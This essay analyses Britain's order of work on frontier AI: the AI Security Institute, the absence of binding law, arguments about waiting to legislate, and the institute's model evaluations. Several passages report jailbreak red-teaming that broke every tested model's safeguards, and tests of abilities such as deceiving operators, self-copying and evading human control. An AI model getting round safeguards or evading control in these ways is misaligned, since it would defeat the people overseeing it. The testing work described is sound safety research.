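# Building state expertise before legislating on AI: the British approach and whether it leads to binding rules

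## What Britain built first and what it left for later

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. Ministers founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute to study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has since hired more than a hundred technical specialists and examined models from leading American developers, several of them before public release. Over the same three years, Parliament passed no law that puts safety duties on the companies developing such models. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reported in *Guardrails for growth* that Britain had an internationally recognised centre for testing AI but no legislative framework for frontier AI.

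Defenders of this order consider it deliberate. Capacity-first sequencing means building a state's technical expertise and evidence on AI before passing binding rules, with the intention that the rules follow. It rests on a theory of change, an account of how an action should bring about a goal. In the British version, the state hires people who understand the models, developers let those people examine them, and legislators use the resulting evidence to write rules. Officials start out knowing far less about the models than the developers do (the information gap), so defenders argue that they would write poor rules if they legislated first.

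When the institute opened, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) said that understanding the risks came first and would "then inform our regulatory framework for AI". This committed the government to an order of work but not to an Act of Parliament, and the framework had no statute behind it at the time.

### Two positions that look similar

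A government that has decided never to regulate AI can still pay for a laboratory, because it may want advice on national security or a seat at international meetings. For the first few years it looks the same from outside as a capacity-first government, since both have experts and neither has a law. They differ in intention, which outsiders can judge only by whether ministers have promised a law and whether they have made that promise hard to break. Ministers can make it hard to break with a commitment device, which is a trigger, deadline, expiry date or delegated power that makes a promised law harder to abandon.

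The other neighbouring position is regulation by existing regulators. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the financial regulator deals with it; if a hospital uses the same model to read scans, the medical devices regulator does. This was British policy before AISI existed, and ministers set it out in a White Paper (a formal statement of policy, often issued before legislation) on 29 March 2023. They planned neither a new AI law nor a new regulator, as the legal blog Inside Privacy reported in *UK government adopts a pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Regulators would instead apply five principles, which the safety professionals' body IOSH listed in *Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation* (2023). An AI system should be safe, secure and reliable. The people behind it should be suitably open about it and able to explain what it does. It should treat people fairly, someone should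 be answerable for it, and anyone it harms should be able to challenge the outcome and have it put right.

The principles were non-statutory, so they rested only on policy and agreement, not on an Act of Parliament that courts could enforce. In its consultation on the White Paper, the UK government did ask for views on a statutory duty for regulators to have "due regard" to the principles. Some businesses and regulators already thought the voluntary version would be too weak, according to the law firm Walker Morris (2023), and some regulators doubted that they had a legal basis for taking the principles into account at all. Three years later the principles were still non-statutory, and a speaker in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 again asked for them to be put on a statutory footing (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

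Britain already regulates AI by sector. Data protection, equality and product safety law apply to a company that uses a model, whether or not a frontier bill passes. But a sector regulator deals with a model once someone puts it to a particular use, and a frontier model can be dangerous before then, for instance if it can help someone plan a cyberattack on the day of its release. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute praised the sector approach as adaptable but found that many regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise for it, and thought that frontier models might need a more centralised approach.

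Britain has run two AI policies at once. Sector regulators oversee uses of AI, while for the underlying frontier models the government has put building expertise ahead of legislation. Ministers have sometimes answered questions about the second policy with statements about the first. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers, and the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

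### What the institute is and what it cannot do

AISI grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a small government team that had operated since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The founding paper gave the new institute three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic research on making AI safe, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public.

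An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The founding paper named four early priorities for evaluation: abilities that help criminals or hostile states, such as work on chemical weapons; effects on society; the strength of a system's own safeguards; and abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Some of this work is pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before the developer makes it available to users. The AI Security Institute says it began pre-release testing in the winter of 2023–24. Late in 2024 it published tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had run jointly with its American counterpart.

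Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to a letter he sent the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later (Kyle, 2025). In a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the name better described what the staff had always done. He said they worked on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and did not focus mainly on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper, however, had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, so the new name came with a narrower description of the remit. Kyle kept the danger of AI systems acting against human direction within that remit and added a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

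Until the summer of 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that July, broke the department up. The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. It also announced an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to lead on strategy. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the think tank Institute for Government, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake that would scatter work on technology across three departments. The move could still benefit AISI by placing it closer to the prime minister.

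No Act of Parliament created or protects AISI, which is why a minister could rename it in a speech and a prime minister could move it in a reorganisation. A future government could close it in much the same way.

AISI also has no power over companies. In the founding paper, the department stated that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not certify any system as safe, and that it would bear no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Companies would share information voluntarily. AISI cannot legally compel a developer to hand over a new model. If its scientists find a dangerous ability, they can tell the developer and ministers, but they cannot delay the release. In 2026 the MPs on the business committee, who admire the institute's work, wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute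 and a company disagree about safety.

The institute's remaining tool is advice, which can be blunt. In a letter of 29 November 2026, the AI Security Institute (2026) told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

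### How a British law comes about

A law on AI developers would normally begin as a promise in a party's manifesto, the programme for government it publishes before an election. Labour's manifesto of June 2024 promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. A manifesto has no legal force, but by convention the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, does not vote down a bill at second reading if it carries out one of the governing party's manifesto promises.

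At the opening of each parliamentary session, the monarch reads out the King's Speech, which ministers write and which lists the laws they intend to introduce. The government still has to draft each bill, often after a public consultation, and find time for it in Parliament.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns the security of computer systems behind essential services such as energy and health, had government support but was still in Parliament more than a year after it was introduced. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists the dates. Ministers introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 (first reading, a formality). MPs debated its general purpose on 6 January 2026 (second reading), and a smaller group went through the text line by line in February (committee stage). The whole House considered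 further changes and gave its final approval on 16 June (report stage and third reading). The bill then went through the same stages in the Lords, and by 24 November it was back in the Commons, where MPs considered the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). A bill becomes an Act once both Houses agree on one text and the monarch gives Royal Assent.

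Members of either House, including ministers, can propose changes to a bill's text, called amendments, so a subject can enter the law without a bill of its own. In October 2026 the government used the cyber bill in this way for a provision on AI incidents. An Act can also let ministers fill in the details later through secondary legislation, which Parliament examines far more lightly than a bill. The AI provision is of this type. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow it. Ministers may leave such a power unused for years, so companies do not necessarily have new duties once an Act passes.

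Select committees are separate from this sequence. They are cross-party groups of members who examine what a government department spends and does, take evidence from witnesses and publish recommendations. The business committee, for example, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. A committee cannot make law or force ministers to adopt its advice, but ministers are expected to reply in writing, which puts them on record. In one reply to the former science committee, the government agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, promised to consult on it shortly and said it would put AISI on a statutory footing, as SCL reported in *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. No such bill had appeared by the summer of 2026.

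### Timeline

- **29 March 2023:** The government publishes its White Paper, with five non-statutory principles for existing regulators.
- **April 2023:** The Foundation Model Taskforce begins work.
- **November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **17 July 2024:** The King's Speech includes a plan to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models.
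- **14 February 2025:** Peter Kyle renames the institute the AI Security Institute.
- **12 November 2025:** Ministers introduce the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- **22 July 2026:** The government announces AISI's move to the Cabinet Office.
- **19 October 2026:** The government tables an amendment on AI incidents to the cyber bill.
- **18 November 2026:** The business committee publishes *Guardrails for growth*, which lists ten gaps in the British framework.
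- **30 November 2026:** Burnham cites AISI's letter before a parliamentary committee and calls for a G20 agreement on AI.

### Two rival predictions

People who agree on every date in that list still disagree about where the sequence leads. One prediction is that building state expertise leads to binding rules. On this view, as the institute learns more and the information gap narrows, ministers find it harder to plead ignorance, and officials can draft duties that developers can meet and inspectors can check. Meanwhile, companies cooperate because they expect a law to follow if voluntary cooperation fails. If this is right, we would expect British rules to draw on AISI's tests and findings, and AISI or another body to gain the powers that AISI lacks.

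The rival prediction is the displacement of legislation, in which a voluntary arrangement lowers the chance that a law is passed. A working institute reassures ministers and the public that someone is monitoring AI. Companies can argue that their cooperation makes compulsion unnecessary, and ministers who depend on their goodwill become reluctant to risk losing it. If this prediction is right, the institute would grow while the bill is delayed, and ministers would point to the institute when asked to legislate.

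Some of the record fits both predictions. In April 2026 an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions. Under the first prediction, this reply can be read as describing the evidence-gathering stage. It also fits the second, because the MP asked about a legal requirement and the minister responded by describing the role of an institute.

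Parliament might eventually pass an AI law because of what AISI found, because a serious incident frightened voters, or because other countries had moved first. The theory of change would have worked as its supporters describe only in the first case. The law's content and ministers' reasons for introducing it are therefore better evidence of whether the theory worked than the law's date.

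## The argument for expertise before legislation

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak argued for building expertise before legislating. Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Even so, he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", citing a standing presumption in favour of innovation. He also said it was difficult to write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand", so the government would first learn to evaluate AI models itself.

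Sunak appealed to ignorance and to a presumption in favour of innovation almost together, but only the argument from ignorance is a reason to build expertise before legislating. Once the institute has learned what the government didn't know, that argument becomes one for legislating. A minister who holds a presumption in favour of innovation can still decline to legislate, however much the institute finds out.

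The fullest official version followed in February 2024, when ministers answered the consultation on the White Paper. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), they wrote that AI would require legislation in every country "once understanding of risk has matured". Taken together, the speech and the response give an argument with six premises:

1. Frontier AI will eventually need binding rules. One flaw in a general-purpose model can cause harm in many sectors at once, and no existing regulator's remit neatly covers the developer.
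2. The state does not yet know enough to write good rules. Ministers described the government's first challenge as "one of knowledge".
3. A premature law does damage. It could miss the real risks, "quickly become out of date" or stifle innovation, and it could leave the government less able to adapt.
4. The state can learn without a law. Leading companies had pledged to give the institute priority access to their systems, and voluntary measures would let the government "test and learn what works".
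5. The risks stay tolerable in the meantime. Seven frontier companies had already published their safety policies at the government's request.
6. The state will legislate once it knows enough.

Anyone who accepts all six claims should want the state to build expertise before it legislates. Labour ministers have kept at least the commitment to expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 12 October 2026 that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own products.

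Ministers also doubted whether voluntary measures would keep working. They wrote in 2024 that companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, that commercial incentives might not match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to run if more firms reached the frontier.

The UK government also attached conditions to its promise to legislate. It would consider binding measures if existing safeguards were no longer adequate and it had found targeted measures that would work. It would also have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures properly, conclude that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and be confident that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. None of these conditions has a deadline, and ministers judge whether each is met, so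 they can delay legislation by deciding that any one of them is not.

### What the state does not know

Part of the information gap is what developers know but don't disclose. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of what they know about their products remains proprietary, and commercial considerations make it hard for them to share their risk assessments. A state can narrow this part of the gap by obtaining documents that companies volunteer or are legally required to provide.

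Developers share the rest of the government's ignorance. In the 2024 response, ministers pointed out that developers do not always know what a model can do until someone tests it. A disclosure duty cannot supply this information until someone has run the tests, and a state that wants results independent of the company needs its own testers. Sunak added that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, which seems right for subjects such as weapons, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

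This is a good argument for having an institute but a weaker one for delaying a law, because Parliament could require companies to disclose what they already know while the institute's testers work on questions no one has answered yet.

On the day of the speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's claim of ignorance about AI "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He pointed to a large body of recent work explaining how AI systems work and mapping their social and ethical risks. Sunak and Mittelstadt could both be right, about different risks. By 2023 researchers knew a good deal about how hiring software discriminates, but nobody could say with the same confidence whether the next frontier model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Sunak's argument applies to risks like the chemical weapon, but does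 little to justify waiting to legislate on discrimination by hiring software.

### Fixing the wrong definition in law

A law on frontier AI has to specify which models it covers. In 2024 ministers suggested combining the computing power used to train a model with the model's scores on tests of ability in risky areas. They thought the combination predicted capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being, and they wanted thresholds that could change quickly. If Parliament instead wrote a fixed amount of computing power into an Act, and developers then found more efficient training methods, the Act could miss a dangerous new model while still covering a harmless older one until Parliament found time to amend it.

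*Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson's review of how industrial democracies have managed such risks, groups AI with synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Each name covers a changing set of activities with different risks, so rules aimed at the name tend to cover too much or too little. For example, legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined the banned work so poorly that scientists easily worked around them.

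The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on what the law requires of the companies above it. If the law forbids them to release a model, a mistake could be very expensive. If it only requires them to register the model with the government, a threshold that covers too many companies mainly creates unnecessary paperwork. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) consider that burden practically negligible compared with the risks of AI. They also think that crude thresholds may be the only workable ones until government agencies can evaluate models well. A threshold that covers too few companies would still miss dangerous models, but without a law the state misses every model whose developer doesn't disclose it. The argument that premature laws do damage is therefore fairly strong for prohibitions but weak for registration requirements.

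### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Businesses, workers and customers have by then organised their activities around the technology, and they resist changes to it. Parson gives the example of industrial countries, which started cleaning up cars only after putting millions of polluting ones on the road.

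Sunak's argument uses the first half of the dilemma. The second half counts against waiting, because companies and public services keep building on frontier models while the institute learns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on past cases, including tobacco, to argue that early opportunities for policymaking are important and that legislators should use them to build flexible frameworks.

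Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge's own remedy was to favour decisions that people could cheaply reverse, rather than to wait. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Where nobody can know that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little. He also preferred technologies whose faults people could find and correct quickly. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these answers. Collingridge was writing about technologies such as power stations, not statutes, but if his advice carries over, it favours a modest law that Parliament can easily amend over both a sweeping statute and no statute.

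The dilemma has also proved less disabling than it sounds, because many new technologies produce familiar risks. Regulators who already understood a pollutant could act on it when a new kind of factory emitted it, though Parson finds that they usually acted late.

Civil nuclear power is a harder case for Sunak, because engineers really did lack the knowledge to calculate reliably the chance of rare, complicated accidents. States required many layers of safeguards anyway, and the accidents that followed killed far fewer people than many had feared. Parson uses an estimate of about 4,000 early cancer deaths for Chernobyl, by far the worst of them. Pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson attributes the nuclear record to unusually good conditions for control, with few sites, competent operators and hardly any political opposition to strict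 safety rules. Parson concedes that a few decades without a larger disaster cannot prove that anyone has mastered a rare risk. But the case does show that a state can regulate something it does not fully understand, provided it has firm control over the people who operate it.

Frontier AI meets some of those conditions. Only a few companies develop the most powerful models. But strict AI rules have many opponents, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with enough hardware can run it.

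### A worked example

*The value of waiting in lawmaking*, a law and economics paper by Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004), compares making a law to making an investment. Legislators are unsure what a law will bring, cannot recover the cost of making it if it turns out badly, and can put it off. An investor in that position may do well to wait for better information, even when the project already looks profitable. According to the summary in Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, delay makes more sense when more of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty is falling faster, the rule's value grows more with time, and its immediate benefits are smaller.

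A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the British argument. Suppose a good AI law has a value of 100 and a bad one has a value of −40. If Parliament drafts the law now, the law has a 0.4 chance of being good. If the state builds expertise first, the chance rises to 0.8, but we subtract 10 for the harm that a law would have prevented during the wait.

Legislating now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = 16.

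A law passed after learning is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 40 = 72. If that law were certain to come, waiting would be worth 72 − 10 = 62 and would be better than legislating now. But the law might never come, in which case the state gets nothing and still bears the harm. If *s* is the chance that the law does come, waiting is worth 72*s* − 10. This exceeds 16, the value of legislating now, only when *s* is more than 26/72, or about 0.36.

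That result favors building capacity first, even if the government is more likely than not to break its promise, because the later law is so much better than the early one.

Parliaments do amend laws, but the calculation assumes that a bad early law is permanent. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that Parliament repairs a bad early law, and that the repaired law is worth the full 100. A bad early law is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 30 on average, and legislating now is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 30 = 58. Waiting is then better only if the government is almost certain to keep its word, with *s* above 68/72, or about 0.94.

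A defender of waiting could fairly reply that Parliament might repair a bad later law too. That brings the figure down to 0.79, which is still a lot to ask of a political promise. Other changes to the numbers also matter, though less:

| Assumptions | Legislating now | Waiting | Waiting wins if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 72*s* − 10 | 0.36 |
| Learning raises the chance of a good law only to 0.6 | 16 | 44*s* − 10 | 0.59 |
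| Waiting costs 30 instead of 10 | 16 | 72*s* − 30 | 0.64 |
| Parliament may repair a bad law, early or late | 58 | 86*s* − 10 | 0.79 |
| Parliament may repair a bad early law only | 58 | 72*s* − 10 | 0.94 |

So the case for waiting rests mostly on *s* and on how hard laws are to amend. Britain seems able to legislate early and correct mistakes later, because Parliament can change any Act by a simple majority and an Act can let ministers adjust details through secondary legislation. But parliamentary time is scarce, and amendments to a flawed AI law would have to compete with other business, so the chance of fixing it is probably well above zero but far from certain.

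The comparison with an investor is too favourable to governments when it comes to *s*. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, repeats a warning from earlier management research that waiting counts as holding an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses and a real decision still to come. A company that runs a trial usually controls the budget for the next stage. Ministers who decide to wait may have left office by the time the evidence arrives, and their successors may want something else. In practice, *s* depends heavily on what companies and ministers stand to gain from the voluntary arrangement.

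In the starting case, if the losses from waiting exceed 56, waiting is the worse choice even when a law is certain to follow. People who expect frontier AI to cause a catastrophe within a few years will put the losses well above that, and no plausible improvement in drafting will persuade them to wait. Fagan and Khan model a version of this worry, in which a crisis may arrive before the law does. They add that people prepare for a rule they expect soon and neglect one that is far off, so the best date for a rule is earlier when private preparation makes it work better. An AI developer that expected legal duties next year, for example, would have reason to hire for them now. The model supports this point only loosely, because it assumes that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, which is unlikely to be true of regulators and the companies they regulate.

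### Legislating and learning together

Parliament can do more than legislate now or wait, because some laws produce information. Parisi and colleagues extend their model to a law that legislators learn from once it is in force, and this benefit is a reason to act sooner. Others, whose work Fagan and Khan review, recommend temporary laws, which lapse unless renewed, or laws that take effect in stages, so that legislators can see how people respond before committing further.

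Casper and colleagues apply this to AI in a direct reply to the argument from ignorance. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do their work. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. Limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules such as a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules such as labelling sooner, because people use labels to find out what they are eating.

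The paper lists fifteen goals for a government that wants evidence. The first is to set up an institute like AISI. Most of the others are duties on developers, such as registering frontier models, reporting serious incidents and having outsiders assess the risks. The paper scored seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that Britain had achieved only the first goal.

This weakens the British argument at a particular point. The government's 2024 conditions require it to know, before legislating, which measures would reduce risk. That is a sensible test for a prohibition. Applied to a reporting duty it is close to circular, because the state wants the reports in order to find out. (How much evidence a substantive rule needs is a separate dispute.)

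Companies might object that reporting duties are a burden, or the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding items on the list, such as risk assessments. They add that if legislators later go further because of what they learn from the reports, that is how evidence-based policy should work. Both answers are reasonable. A harder problem is that reports are useless to a government with nobody able to read them critically, and in 2023 Britain had few such people. So the third option also needs an institute. It differs from the British approach only on whether the institute should have worked for its first three years without any statutory duties to support it.

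Parliament could also pass a broad law early and fill in the details later. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats vagueness as a form of flexibility. A general standard still applies after unexpected developments that would make a specific rule obsolete, so the less precise a law is, the less reason there is to delay it. An Act might require developers to manage serious risks competently and leave the thresholds to secondary legislation. Parson similarly recommends that technologies with poorly understood risks face early controls that a technically competent body can tighten or loosen, but admits that this transfers some authority from elected legislators to experts. Ministers might also never set the thresholds that the Act left to secondary legislation.

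A more radical proposal would regulate the pace of development. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh, 2026) models companies that learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass. They learn faster by scaling up but may irreversibly release something dangerous, while waiting delays the benefits. Koh proves that a cap on the technology's growth in a given period, adjusted as knowledge improves, gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the learning process turns out to be. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon, which is useful for a policy that depends on promises about the future. To apply such a cap to AI, Britain would need an agreed measure of growth and a body with the legal power to enforce the cap, neither of which it has.

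### The causal chain and what it assumes

The theory of change behind the British order of work has four links, each of which can fail separately.

| Link | What should happen | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | The state hires people who understand frontier models | Specialists will work for the state, stay there and keep their independence from the companies |
| Access | Developers let those people test their models | Cooperation remains in the developers' interest, even when the findings may hurt them |
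| Evidence | The tests show what a rule should require | Findings are reliable, and do not go stale before anyone can legislate |
| Legislation | Ministers propose a law based on the findings, and Parliament passes it | Ministers still want a law and will spend parliamentary time on it |

Hiring experts does not guarantee good advice. Genus and Stirling cite Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the environment in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. A state that keeps most of its frontier AI expertise in one institute should worry about relying on a similar mistake, especially if outsiders cannot repeat the institute's tests.

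The state's access to AI models depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. A company has most reason to withdraw access when it expects an unwelcome result, which is when the state most needs to see the model.

The worked example assumes that learning raises the chance of a good law to 0.8 and that the chance stays there, but AI models keep changing. If each generation raises new questions as fast as the institute answers the old ones, understanding of risk will never mature in the sense that ministers meant in 2024, and they can truthfully keep saying that it is too early to legislate.

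The last step in the argument, from expertise to legislation, depends on more than knowledge. Better hiring, access and testing can help the government understand AI. But even if AISI does its job perfectly, ministers may hold back because they fear losing investment, want to stay close to the United States or have other bills to pass.

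## How the institute built expertise and tests without a statute

Hiring has probably gone better than any other part of the British plan. The AI Security Institute had a little over 30 technical staff in May 2024, half a year after it opened, according to its *Fourth progress report*. By October 2026 it had "over a hundred", Narayan (2026) told an audience at Imperial College London in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

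### Money and computing power

In 2023 the government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, an initial £100 million. The June 2025 Spending Review set AISI's current settlement at £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That October DSIT, the department that then housed AISI, spread the sum over four years, at £60 million a year from 2026/27 (DSIT, 2025).

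AISI's budget for 2025/26 was £66 million, so the settlement began with a cut. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than the £66 million did. DSIT said the money was to "maintain current operations". Over the same years, DSIT planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a state funder of high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. The plan for AISI was modest for a government that justified waiting to legislate by the need to catch up with developers.

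Ministers have since allocated more money, though much of it goes to related programmes rather than to testing models. In June 2026 they reportedly set aside roughly £115 million for an AI incident centre and a biosecurity programme. On 24 October they announced a larger package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It also expanded AISI's funding, but its largest single item was £165 million for biosecurity, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026).

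Some of the new resources come from the companies whose models AISI tests. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) puts the lab's backing at up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million of resources together. But AISI's core budget is public money, which gives its testers some independence from the companies.

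The AI Security Institute says it also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing. Few university laboratories could offer researchers similar access.

### Why hiring needed no Act

Ministers can set up a team inside a department without an Act of Parliament, using money Parliament votes the department each year. The team needs no legal power to test a model if the developer consents. Creating a statutory body is slower. Ministers announced ARIA, which needed its own Act, in February 2021, and it did not formally exist until January 2023. The taskforce that became AISI was testing unreleased models within a year of starting work.

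Pay was the obvious obstacle to hiring, because a frontier developer can offer a good researcher several times a civil service salary. AISI narrows the gap by adding a technical allowance to the standard salary, and its job adverts have offered the most senior specialists about £145,000. The private sector still pays more, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government.

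The AI Security Institute (AISI) described itself in its recruitment material as "a startup in government" and promised large computing resources, a close-knit team and priority access to top models. Its early recruits included senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But researchers who joined to examine unreleased models have less reason to stay if companies stop providing them. AISI could therefore lose staff as well as results if it went without access for long.

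A regulator would probably have hired more slowly at first, because Parliament would have had to create it, or widen the powers of an existing one, before it could do much. Enforcement also involves a lot of casework, which research scientists tend not to enjoy. And a developer's engineers may talk less freely to an official who can fine their employer.

After the first few years, a regulator might have kept staff more easily than AISI. The Financial Conduct Authority, for example, sets its own pay and charges fees to the firms it oversees, so it depends much less on civil service salaries or the next spending review. A regulator with a legal right to test models could also have promised recruits access that no company could withdraw. So the lack of a statute helped AISI mainly by letting it start quickly.

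Narayan's October speech used a historical example to argue for building expertise. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but these achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors at first. The example shows why laws need capable officials, but it gives little support to delaying a law, because the Factory Act of 1833 both created the inspectors and gave them the power to enter mills.

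### What the institute tests

The AI Security Institute's main evaluations cover cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, autonomy (how much a model can do without human help) and safeguards. For its first two years, the institute shared the results mostly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It then published combined results from more than 30 models released up to October 2025 in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

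The biology tests start with more than 280 open-ended questions about experiments and laboratory technique. People with PhDs in relevant subjects, or equivalent experience, scored 38% on them. Models passed that score at the beginning of 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored 60% higher than the experts, or about 61%. AISI also asks models to write instructions for laboratory procedures. AI judges mark these on a ten-point scale, and AISI has tried out some of them in a laboratory to check that the marks are valid.

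A model with extensive biology knowledge may still be little help to an amateur, so AISI studied amateurs directly. People without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The group with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. That is a large effect, but the success rate it implies depends on how well the internet group did. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with a model would have. If half had, the figure would be about 82%.

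In other studies, novices completed difficult hands-on laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weaker evidence that the model helped, since more determined people may also have asked more questions.

AISI's staff pose as attackers in the safeguards tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them in London trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon, then using a custom algorithm when it refused. AISI had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's refusals across many harmful requests, for every system it tested.

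Some models' safeguards took far more work to break than others. An AISI expert broke one model's biological safeguards in 10 minutes using an attack that was already public. Breaking those of a model released six months later took more than seven hours and required the expert to develop a new attack. AISI also compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, meaning ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). Resistance seems to depend mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defending its model. This may be the most useful finding in the *Trends Report* for legislators, because a law can require developers to make that effort.

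The autonomy tests include software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. AISI also tests for abilities that could help a model evade human control, and found that some of these were improving in controlled conditions.

### Cyber tests that did not last

In AISI's basic cyber tests, a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that there are 95 of these tests at four levels of difficulty, and that AISI built the advanced ones with two security firms.

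The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress on cyber tasks by how long the tasks take a human expert. It has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. It can then rate a model by the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. Three months later it estimated 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the length would grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one.

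Models improved faster than even the faster estimate predicted. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or about five and a half doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would have reached 12 hours a little over two years after Sonnet 4.5's release in September 2025. But by the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was solving all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

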